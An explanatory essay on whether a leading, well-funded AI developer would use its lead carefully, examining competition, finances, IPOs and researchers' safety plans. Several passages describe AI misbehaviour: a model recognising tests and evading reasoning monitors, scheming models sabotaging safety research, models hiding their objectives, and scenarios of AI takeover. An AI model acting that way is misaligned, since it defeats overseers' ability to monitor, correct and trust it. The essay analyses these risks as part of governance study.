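# Whether a leading, well-funded AI developer would use its power well, and how profit pressure affects safety decisions

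## What a lead, money and safety mean at an AI developer

A frontier developer trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. At the end of 2026, three American companies hold the top places, in an order that keeps changing: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and its underlying GPT models; and Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind makes the Gemini models. Anthropic openly acknowledges that its product could do great harm. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026, before it sold shares to the public, it warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Hindustan Times reported.

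People who work on AI governance disagree about whether a developer far ahead of its rivals, with ample time and money, would be careful and would use what it had built to benefit anyone but itself. Some expect such a developer to slow down and do the safety work, since a catastrophe would ruin it along with everyone else. Others think profit and competition determine these choices whoever is in charge. Another worry is that a leader nobody can hold in check is dangerous however well it builds its models.

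A company can be ahead, have money or be free of outside control without having the other two, though the question combines all three. Google DeepMind is funded by the profits of its parent, Alphabet. Anthropic gets its money from customers and from selling shares. OpenAI also has revenue, but it depends heavily on investors, who have to agree to keep funding it. It released the top-ranked model of September 2026 in a quarter when its operating loss was larger than its revenue, according to figures in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

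### What a safety decision is

Safety decisions inside a company are mostly about time and computing power. The company has to decide how many weeks to test a new model before customers get it, what to do if the tests find something bad, and whether to release the model and to whom. Chips running safety research cannot also train the next model or serve customers, so the company has to divide them among these uses. Occasionally it also has to decide whether to stop a training run that has already cost a great deal.

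OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 is a recent case. Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the system card, the developer's report on its tests, in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI judged that the model met the "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities in its own safety rules, and the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which none of its previously released models had met. The model also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI adjusted what the model refuses to do, tightened its monitoring and released it. Mowshowitz credited the company with reporting all this plainly, but he doubted that the added steps would be enough when it mattered most. OpenAI was stricter with another model, GPT-6 Cyber, which only approved security customers can use.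 In testing, that model had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

Few people make these decisions. Chief executive Dario Amodei and his co-founders make them at Anthropic. Sam Altman makes them at OpenAI, where the company's president, Greg Brockman, oversees product development. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and answers to Alphabet's management. Safety staff and testers advise these executives, and boards of directors can overrule or dismiss them, but usually the developer sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides.

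A developer's safety cost, which researchers also call the alignment tax, is the time, computing power, revenue or capability it gives up to make a model safer. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it is running. Setting aside a tenth of that contract for safety research would divert about $310 million a month from developing the next model and serving customers. Time may be harder to find than money. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

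### Careful and benevolent

A developer is careful if it takes the steps that lower the chance of accidents, misuse and loss of control. It is benevolent if it uses its power to benefit people outside the company, which includes sharing that power and accepting limits on it.

A company can be careful with its AI without being benevolent. Suppose it tests its best model for a year, keeps it secure from thieves and terrorists, and never loses control of it. The company could still use the model to drive one industry after another out of business, keep the profits, and refuse to let any court or government see what instructions it gives the model.

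An AI catastrophe would probably destroy the developer too, so even a selfish leader has some reason to be careful, though perhaps less careful than the rest of the world would like, since others would bear most of the harm. The leader has no comparable selfish reason to give power away. Good testing or a restricted release like that of GPT-6 Cyber is therefore weak evidence of what a company would do with a decisive advantage.

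### How large leads are

A developer's lead is the number of months a rival would need to match its current capability. The developer can use some of that time for safety work, but this lets the rival get closer. Leads are currently short.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a common measure of AI models' abilities from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single scale. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that no model has led for as long since. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place changed hands 17 times from February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4, to June 2026. The median time at the top was about seven weeks.

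These figures track individual models, so a company's lead can last longer than any one model's. On Epoch AI's list, o1 took the record in December 2024 from another OpenAI model, o1-mini, released that September. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record on 31 March 2025. OpenAI as a company therefore led for more than six months, nearly twice as long as o1 did.

Epoch's trend can also be used to convert points roughly into months, because the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's September 2026 model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That two-point lead is worth a little under two months. Even this estimate may be too exact, since Epoch's confidence interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, an April 2026 model that scored 161, runs from 158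 to 170. The leader also depends on the subject. Astra set a record in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164.

By November the order had changed again. On a separate scale, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with a score of 65. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second at about 62, five points above the company's September model, and Carbon at 60. OpenAI gained those five points in about ten weeks, and at that rate it would close Anthropic's three-point lead in perhaps six. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also topped Epoch's index. Hong (2026) tried both on real tasks from Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A lead on an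 index shows how far a developer is ahead of its rivals but doesn't show how much power the lead gives it.

How long a lead is also depends on which rival the developer is worried about. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. It also puts the average gap at eight points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the usual pace. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, scored just below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released seven months earlier. The gap is therefore probably better described as four to seven months. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models as a group have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. A developer worried only about Chinese competitors thus has several times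 as much time as one worried about another American developer.

Nearly all of this rests on models that outsiders can test, and a company's best model may not be among them. OpenAI announced its model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Epoch's list puts Google in front for about two weeks before that release, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6, although OpenAI had already announced o3, which went on to score 147. The version OpenAI released may have differed from the one it announced. A company can also use an unreleased model for its own work. Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's prospectus closely for thezvi, thinks the core of its business plan is that its models will increasingly build their own successors. If that works, the model that matters most could be one no customer has seen. Rivals have unreleased models too, so the gap between companies could be smaller than public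 models suggest, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is.

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei urged the whole industry to slow down (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). He argued that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment, the work of making models do what people intend. No developer has had a measured lead that long since GPT-4's first year.

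### Money and financial slack

Financial slack is money that a developer can use without having to satisfy investors or lenders or bring in near-term revenue. A company can hold a lot of cash and still have little slack.

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, against $4.6 billion in all of 2025. It also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year. Some $72 billion of that loss came from accounting charges on convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares, and on similar instruments, because the liability on the company's books grew as its value rose. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* attributes the loss largely to the cost of computing power, which appears to be a misreading. The business itself was close to breaking even, with an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter. On 30 June it still held $112.4 billion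 in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, out of the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding.

On 18 November Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share, above its announced range of $70 to $78. This valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Buyers paid $81.3 billion for 980 million shares, the largest stock-market debut on record. About $79.4 billion of this went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders (HeadTopics, *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*). A private placement at the same price was to bring in another $26 billion from companies that included Nvidia, Microsoft and Google (HeadTopics, *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*). The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, later dipped below $83, and in early December were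 45% above the offer price.

The proceeds and the June balance together come to more than $230 billion, less whatever Anthropic has spent since. Business Today puts the company's commitments for computing power at more than $70 billion within twelve months, more than $450 billion by 2030 and a further $450 billion by 2045, while Mowshowitz puts the total nearer $800 billion. Most of the cloud agreements are noncancelable, and Anthropic owes Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. The payments due in the next year are not far below the company's annualised revenue, which was $81 billion at the end of October. If Anthropic stopped a training run, it would still have to pay for the chips. It could use them for safety research or to serve customers, so a pause need not waste them, but pausing would save very little money.

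OpenAI has much less money in hand and a weaker business. It reported more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, which warns that the two companies have counted revenue differently. Annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. OpenAI has also committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade.

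Investors have become harder to persuade. The Israeli site ynet's *האוויר יצא מהבועה* ("The air has gone out of the bubble"), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI cut its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, and was still struggling to fill the round at the start of December. One investor called OpenAI the biggest loser from Anthropic's share sale, since the two companies draw largely on the same backers. According to the same article, OpenAI will burn about $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. At that rate, the money it has would last about three years.

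OpenAI's own listing has moved to 2027. In a September interview, Altman ruled out listing in 2026, which he called an "ill-advised moment", and named safety and alignment among the things the company had to deal with first (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). That may have been a safety decision with a real cost, but a company with losses on this scale could also have had commercial reasons to wait. Brockman said in November that OpenAI would be ready to list in 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, and ynet gives the first half of that year as the current plan.

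Google DeepMind doesn't need to sell shares to pay for a model, because Alphabet's other businesses earn the money. Google is rich enough to be Anthropic's shareholder and supplier as well as its rival. But Alphabet decides how much of this financial slack DeepMind gets.

Anthropic's seven founders kept control of the company when it sold stock to the public. Together they hold 50.1% of the votes, and a trust appoints some of the directors. Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, told DT Next that "ultimately the founders are accountable to themselves". The founders therefore don't depend on shareholders as they do on suppliers. Amodei said on the day of the listing that a stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic whom investment managers consulted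 before the sale, also expects the company to choose safety over making money. He agreed with that priority but thought it might deter some investors.

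## The case that a well-funded leader would be careful

Underwood's expectation depends on a judgement about the people who run Anthropic. The general case that a leading developer would be careful requires only that its managers want to survive, believe their models could become dangerous, and have enough time and money to act on that belief.

Researchers need months to find out whether a model deceives its testers, retrain it, and check that the retraining worked. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, treats this need for time as the basic reason to slow development. He argues that a developer will eventually fail if it doesn't have enough time at each stage to make the next generation of models safe. The amount of time available still matters even if AI systems do most of the safety research.

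Unlike a company in a close race, a leader can spend months on safety work without being overtaken. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". The developer slows down on its own, so no rival has to agree to the slowdown and no government has to enforce it.

A developer with cash also has less reason to hurry, because it can hold back a new model and keep selling the old one, while a developer that depends on next quarter's sales has to sell what it has just built, whether or not it has tested it. Even OpenAI, despite its heavy losses, could probably afford to hold a model back for nine months, which would use about a quarter of its money.

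Founders also share the risk of a catastrophe. In a hypothetical example from Carlsmith, two countries can each rush to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The risk of extinction is 10% if neither rushes and 50% if one rushes alone. A founder who believed such numbers would have good reason to wait, because rushing alone would add 40 percentage points to their own chance of dying.

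The leader is in the best position to do safety research. Some faults, such as skilled deception, may appear only in the most capable models, which the leader can study months before anyone else. These models are also the most useful tools for doing the research. A safety group without access to them has to study weaker models and hope the results apply to stronger ones.

### Karnofsky's careful project

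Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, wrote two stories in which the world avoids an AI catastrophe. In *Success without dignity*, he says that both rely on many good choices by a leading AI lab and a body that sets and monitors standards.

Karnofsky describes a careful lab that keeps up with its competitors but worries more about alignment than they do. It earns a lot of money and spends much of it on safety. Other companies copy its security and governance, and its staff later take their experience to rivals or into government. It avoids speeding up the race by never releasing anything more advanced than others have already released, which Karnofsky thinks is compatible with large profits. If it gets several months ahead, it uses huge numbers of its AI systems to work on alignment. If that fails, the same systems can help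 produce demonstrations of the danger strong enough to persuade others to stop.

The leading developers don't follow his release rule. They keep overtaking one another with models more capable than anything then available.

Karnofsky considers support for an AI lab the riskiest of his proposals because a lab can do almost unlimited harm and outsiders can't reliably tell whether its leaders will avoid it. He points out that until models are truly dangerous, a lab can always argue that it must move fast and raise money now to do good later. In *Success without dignity*, he also gives the world a real chance of avoiding AI takeover even if nobody makes especially good choices, so he doesn't think everything depends on a careful leader.

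### Greenblatt's graded plans

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to safely use AI systems that may not be trustworthy, sorts plans by how much time and effort governments and developers will give to safety. Plan A requires the most, and in *AI 2040*, an AI Futures Project scenario based on it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Plan B involves less cooperation, and sabotaging rival projects becomes an option. In Plan C, a responsible company leads by one to 12 months and will make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of AI takeover, such as slowing down for several months. In Plan D, the company keeps training more capable models and its safety team cannot stop it.

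Plan C is the scenario in which the leading company is careful. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* condenses a roadmap for it by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project. The company first prepares while its models are too weak to be a major threat. The next phase begins when AI roughly triples the labour going into AI research. From then on, the company has to guard against scheming, in which a model hides its own aims while appearing to cooperate, and it uses its models for as much safety work as it can. It stops raising their general capability once they could, if trustworthy, take over AI research and safety research from people. The company uses most of its lead for this pause but keeps some in reserve, because the AI systems will need time to build their own successors safely after the handover.

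Greenblatt and Larsen write that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover", since a lead of a few months adds too little safety. They also expect real companies to behave much less reasonably than the plan assumes. Their roadmap gives reason to think that a careful leader would do better than a careless one, but it isn't evidence that the leader would be careful, because they assume that from the start.

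The AI Futures Project would rather not depend on a careful leader. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the group, explained in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that Plan A lets several companies in several countries reach similar capabilities so that no single project builds an overwhelming lead.

### A developer nine months ahead

Suppose a developer is nine months ahead of its nearest rival, a much longer lead than any company has now, and its newest model can almost do AI research by itself. If the rival keeps to its usual pace, the developer could pause completely for nine months before losing its lead, or work at half speed for a year and a half.

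Three months is enough for testing and containment. Staff can compare how the model behaves in tests and in ordinary use, have it attempt sabotage without being caught by the company's monitors, and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. The developer is still six months ahead after this work. But if staff find a serious fault, the developer has had little time to fix it.

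With six months, the leading developer can attempt a repair. Its researchers can create the fault in other models, test remedies there, retrain the main model, and check the result with tests they kept out of training. This leaves three months, which fits Greenblatt and Larsen's advice to use most but not all of the lead.

Nine months allows a second attempt if the first fails, but by then the rival has an equally good model. If the developer keeps waiting, it falls behind. Greenblatt and Larsen call this "self-immolation" and consider it a serious option. The company could put everything into safety research, give the results to whoever overtakes it, and show governments that it is sincere about the danger. They doubt that a chief executive would allow this or that the new leader would use the research. Still, they think it is quite plausible that it will look like the obviously moral choice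 in hindsight.

The developer can get more safety research done in the time it has by using its AI systems for that work. The table assumes that they triple its pace, which is about the speed-up in AI research labour at the start of the roadmap's second phase. The rival has AI systems too, and the last column shows what happens if they make the rival 50% faster.

| Complete pause | Safety research done, at the old pace | Lead left if the rival keeps its usual pace | Lead left if the rival works 50% faster |
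|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 18 months | 3 months | None |
| 9 months | 27 months | None | Overtaken 3 months earlier |

If a rival makes nine months of ordinary progress in six, a six-month pause that looked prudent uses up a developer's entire nine-month lead. The developer has to guess the rival's speed because it cannot see the rival's unreleased models.

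The threefold gain may also be an overestimate. Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to become the limit at about this stage, because people have to follow the AI systems' work before they can rely on it. More capable systems would then have to wait for people to catch up. A scheming model could also sabotage the research meant to expose it. Whether 27 months of work would be enough depends mostly on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows. It could be ample if the remaining faults are ordinary engineering problems, but it is far too little if people working without AI would need several decades.

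The leader can also use its AI systems to gain more time. Greenblatt and Larsen propose using them to develop ways to verify an international agreement and to produce demonstrations of risk to show to governments. They also list weapons research, which could extend the lead but would give the company or its government a new kind of power.

### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) says its business model insulates safety work from short-term commercial pressure. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. At OpenAI he had clashed with Altman over safety precautions, according to The Information. The founders promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles", Fortune (2024) reported. As i-SCOOP explains, SSI would release nothing before superintelligence, so nobody would have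 to cut an evaluation short to meet a sales target.

Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) reports that SSI still had no product two years later. In the meantime, it raised about $2 billion from investors and reached a valuation of roughly $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. Meta tried and failed to buy the company, but Gross left for Meta in July 2025 and Sutskever took over as chief executive.

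In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia also invested, after seeing some of SSI's closely guarded research. Bloomberg put the sum at $5 billion, according to Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever's AI venture*. SSI, which had relied mainly on Google's chips, gets access to Nvidia's next generation of chips and expects ten times as much computing power within a year. Sutskever said the company had "research that is worthy of scaling up".

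SSI shows that a developer can find investors who will wait at least two years for a product. That supports the argument about money, but SSI isn't evidence of what a leader would do, because nobody outside the company can tell whether it leads in anything. It is also small compared with its competitors. Nvidia's reported $5 billion would cover less than two months of Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI. As SSI needs more computing power, it will need more from its investors, one of which now supplies its chips.

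SSI is free from product deadlines, but its website said in 2025 that it planned to "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead (Fortune, 2025). SSI has no public model, so outsiders cannot check whether safety is ahead.

### Knowing when to stop

A lead is of little use to a developer that stops at the wrong time. If it stops too early, it spends its lead on a model too weak to show the worst problems or help much in solving them, but if it waits too long, the model may already be able to get around its safeguards.

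In *How do we more safely defer to AIs*, Greenblatt proposes handing over to AI systems that are only slightly more capable than automating safety work requires. The roadmap puts the pause at about the same level. But no benchmark shows when a model has reached that level, which depends partly on how well the model does conceptual research, something even experts find hard to judge. Measurement is even less reliable when models recognise that they are being tested, as GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes seemed to.

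A leader will also usually have a respectable argument for continuing a little longer, since next month's model would do better safety research than this month's. Greenblatt and Larsen allow exceptions to their threshold: they would stop earlier if the company were losing the ability to control its models, and later if it had strong evidence that it could keep control of more capable ones. These exceptions are sensible, but a leader that wanted to continue could probably persuade itself that one of them applied. Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to pass the threshold without deliberately deciding to.

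Outsiders may be unable to tell a careful leader from a careless one until it stops scaling up. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* describes an imaginary developer, Magma, whose only objective is to minimise the risk of takeover by AI or by people. Even Magma starts by scaling up aggressively, and the plan isn't meant to let a company justify its actions openly.

Karnofsky thinks people who constantly consider the risks should, in theory, be able to choose a reasonable moment, though he accepts that they have a lot of work to do first. He wants developers to agree in advance which test results require a pause, ideally with outside auditors judging the tests. OpenAI's charter and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were attempts to settle such choices ahead of time.

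### When every developer thinks it is the careful one

OpenAI's founders wanted a safer alternative to Google's lab. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to take more care, and Sutskever later left to start SSI. Each group may have been sincere, but each also added a competitor. Carlsmith points out that a lead gives a developer little extra time if everyone is racing, even if they all want the lead so that they can work on safety.

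Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood, thinks his field focuses too much on plans that assume a responsible developer with a large lead. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), he finds it plausible that a clear leader would be irresponsible. He imagines a company where ten employees take misalignment seriously. They have perhaps 3% of its computing power and no authority to make anyone else's work harder. One commenter thought 0.3% was more realistic and doubted that any useful safety measure could be carried out without disrupting everyone else's work.

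Shlegeris still thinks those ten could substantially reduce the risk. He suggests that responsible companies further back should do safety research that the leader could easily adopt. Karnofsky replies that outsiders can form a rough idea of which companies are more careful, so they don't have to accept every company's view of itself. Both replies are reasonable, but they are about making the best of whichever company leads and don't make it more likely that the leader is careful.

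### How the leader got ahead

A nine-month lead helps the world less if the leader gains it by speeding up than if its rivals slow down. Suppose every developer would reach dangerous capabilities in 24 months. If one speeds up and gets there in 15, it has nine months to study its model before its rivals catch up. But the rivals still get there in month 24, so governments and the public have no more time to prepare than before. If the rivals instead slow down and take 33 months, the leader gets there in month 24 and has the same nine months to study its model, while governments and the public get nine more months to prepare before the rivals catch up.

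Speeding up can also leave the world with less time. The leader's progress may alarm its rivals or show them which methods work. If they then arrive in month 20, the leader has only five months of lead to use, and everyone else has lost four months.

A defender of a fast-moving leader can argue that time is worth more when AI is close to the dangerous level than it is now, because researchers can then work on the kind of system they are worried about. That is a fair reason to prefer getting close to that level early, as long as rivals don't speed up much in response. But the leader loses little by slowing down if its rival progresses mainly by stealing its models and methods. Greenblatt and Larsen note that such a rival slows down when the leader does.

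### How much effort is enough

Suppose 5% of a developer's researchers work on safety, and this is enough for its present models. AI systems then give it the equivalent of ten times as many researchers. If the share working on safety stays the same, the developer gets ten times as much safety research, which may be enough if the problem has become less than ten times harder. But it also has ten times as much labour making its models more capable, so the problem may get harder faster than before.

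The developer might then have to move most of its AI labour to safety just when that labour could extend its lead the most. Developers now put most of their researchers on capabilities and say that competition forces them to. If the nearest rival is still a few months behind when AI systems can do the research, developers could give the same reason then.

Proponents reply that present models are much less dangerous than later ones will be, so spending a small share of resources on safety may be reasonable now and unreasonable later, when the founders' own lives are more obviously at risk. They add that a shortage of computing power may hold back capabilities research more than safety research, in which case extra AI labour would help safety more even if safety's share stayed the same. A developer that plans to change its priorities later could make that plan more believable by starting to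 move researchers and chips to safety now, while its lead is still short and the move requires a sacrifice.

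## The case that profit and competition decide

A developer that plans to put safety first later must still be at the frontier when the time comes. Many critics of AI companies think competition makes this plan worthless. In their view, a company stays at the frontier only by putting returns first, so any developer with a long lead will have got used to doing so.

### Which developers survive

Staying at the frontier is extremely expensive, as Anthropic's computing contracts show. Donors don't have enough money to fund it, so developers rely on investors and large cloud companies, which put their money where they expect it to earn the most. A developer that gives up revenue for safety offers them a lower return, so it raises less, trains a weaker model next time and loses customers to a rival that gave up nothing. Its founders can then change course or fall behind, and either way the companies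 left at the frontier are the ones that put returns first.

This selection argument is about which companies last, so it would hold even if every founder were sincere and investors corrupted no one. A founder who honestly believes that rapid progress and safety go together will find it easier to raise money than one who thinks the next model should wait a year.

OpenAI's history fits the argument well. It began in 2015 as a non-profit and added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. When it raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, investors could ask for their money back unless it converted to a for-profit structure within two years, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI will need to prove it's in the public's best interest*. About a year later, OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose.

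Even a short delay in releasing a model can be costly because growth compounds. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew tenfold in each of the three years to February 2026. At that rate, losing three months of growth would leave year-end revenue 44% lower than it would have been. Growth has slowed since, but revenue in the third quarter was still 47% higher than in the second, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If revenue had stayed flat, Anthropic would have taken in about $5.4 billion less that quarter. These figures probably overstate the cost of holding back one model, since the company would keep selling the old one. Anthropic also had enough cash to cover the $5.4 billion many times over. Losing customers and researchers to a rival during the delay would do more lasting damage.

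The law lets Anthropic and OpenAI give up money for safety, although people sometimes argue that it obliges directors to maximise profit. Anthropic has warned investors that its board may settle conflicts of interest against them, and OpenAI's board must consider only the company's mission when it decides questions of safety and security, as CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* explains. The selection argument is that the people who fund these companies won't let them give up money for safety.

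### How the pressure reaches a decision

Investors rarely have to give orders, because a company that will need more money next year already knows what they would object to. They did intervene openly in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had no board seat, but it joined venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff in pressing for his return, and he was back within five days. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* says that Anthropic's investors and clients spent that weekend asking its general counsel whether the same thing could happen there. Investors can also value a company less because of its principles. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that some might pay less for Anthropic's shares because it is a public benefit corporation.

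A developer signs computing contracts years in advance, based on a sales forecast, and then has to make the sales. Anthropic's cash, including the proceeds of its share sale, would cover about a quarter of its commitments. Customers or new investors have to supply the rest, even if the company later decides to sell less for safety reasons.

The companies that sell Anthropic computing power can also influence it as customers and shareholders. Two business customers bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, and The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* says they are widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft. PitchBook (2026) instead names Amazon and Google as Anthropic's largest revenue counterparties, and also as its largest shareholders. All four companies sell Anthropic computing power. A supplier that is also a major customer or shareholder can do Anthropic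 a lot of damage by withdrawing, so it has influence even if it never threatens to.

Owning shares gives employees a personal stake in the company's profits. OpenAI's staff held valuable equity when they campaigned for Altman, though loyalty and fear for their jobs could also explain what they did. At Anthropic, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, while most existing shareholders have to wait up to 180 days to sell the bulk of theirs. Holding back a model during those months could lower the value of shares that employees cannot yet sell. The many employees who have pledged shares to charity also have a reason to want a high price, because the charity would get more from each share.

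Customers mostly want capable models soon and at a low price. Axios reported that some were looking at cheaper ones in June 2026. A safeguard that makes a model slower, more expensive or more likely to refuse a request can therefore lose sales, and a large customer may want it removed. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company now warns investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay buying or not buy at all.

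The last way profit pressure can affect safety is through small concessions that are each easy to justify. Staff might finish a test a week early, relax a threshold because it rested on old evidence, or release a model because a rival's is no safer. Each choice can be reasonable, and staff can defend it with the argument Karnofsky warned about, that the company needs money now to do good later. According to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, Anthropic maintains in its prospectus that making AI safer requires making it more powerful. There are good reasons to study the strongest models, but a company that believes safety requires more powerful AI can count almost any commercial success as progress on safety, and may not notice when it has given way to pressure.

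### What remains when a developer is ahead and rich

Ample funding and a long lead weaken some of these channels. Public shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, and the company can go for some time without raising more money. Customers also have less influence over a developer that is far ahead. If the next-best model is nine months behind, a buyer who dislikes the leader's safeguards has no equally good alternative.

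The computing contracts remain, and they tend to grow as the company gets richer and can sign larger ones. Staff still care about the share price, which they can now check every day. The habit of justifying concessions also remains. A leading developer can no longer say that a rival would release the same model next month, but it has other reasons to hurry, some of them humane. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing Amodei spoke about losing his father to a disease that later became curable. Someone who expects the next model to help cure diseases has a reason to release it quickly, even if rivals are far behind.

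In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "the pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible". He said Anthropic made things harder for itself by doing more safety work than other companies, and that it was trying to keep up its tenfold growth. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also quotes an earlier remark that if Anthropic stayed on the sidelines, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company".

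Anthropic announced $30 billion of new funding at about the time of the February interview. Chief executives have some reason to exaggerate commercial pressure, since it excuses compromises and makes their safety work sound like a greater sacrifice. Still, it is telling that Anthropic's chief executive talked about survival when investors were offering him so much money. Anthropic was also in a close race, so we can't infer from his remarks how he would feel with a nine-month lead. By November the company was worth about four times as much, and he promised that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure".

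### Self-improvement and rivals in the prospectus

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. In his review for thezvi, Mowshowitz calls this "closing the loop" and reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, Anthropic thinks it needs one of the most dangerous steps in AI development to stay in business, which would be strong evidence for the selection argument from the company itself.

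Other accounts of the filing support part of this reading. Nolan quotes Anthropic as saying its models produce "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Anthropic also warns that misaligned models could undermine this work, and that its ability to measure alignment may decline as models get better at concealing their objectives. According to CBS News, Anthropic told investors that flaws passed from one model to the next could be "difficult to detect or remediate".

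Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November. A Romanian article that draws on TechCrunch, *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale* ("Anthropic warns of the risk of losing control of artificial intelligence"), describes two relevant additions. Anthropic admits that it failed to spot significant accelerations in its own development before they happened, and might miss future ones. It also doesn't expect to be able to use Claude safely to develop new frontier models fully autonomously, without substantial human oversight or people who understand the process. The second statement fits better with a plan to have models do more and more of the work under supervision than with a plan to hand over the whole job soon.

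The claim about losing to rivals rests on Mowshowitz's reading. Even if the wording is as strong as he suggests, a company preparing to sell shares has to list whatever could hurt its business, and falling behind in automated research obviously could. The warning is therefore better evidence that Anthropic fears its competitors than of what it would do if its tests showed that it should stop. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to sound like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic is more careful than it appears in its prospectus, but it also expects investors to dislike such sacrifices.

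In June Anthropic backed a pause in development, but only if several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). A company driven by competition would set that condition, but a careful one might too, if it thought stopping alone would let someone worse take the lead. The condition therefore does little to show which kind of company Anthropic is.

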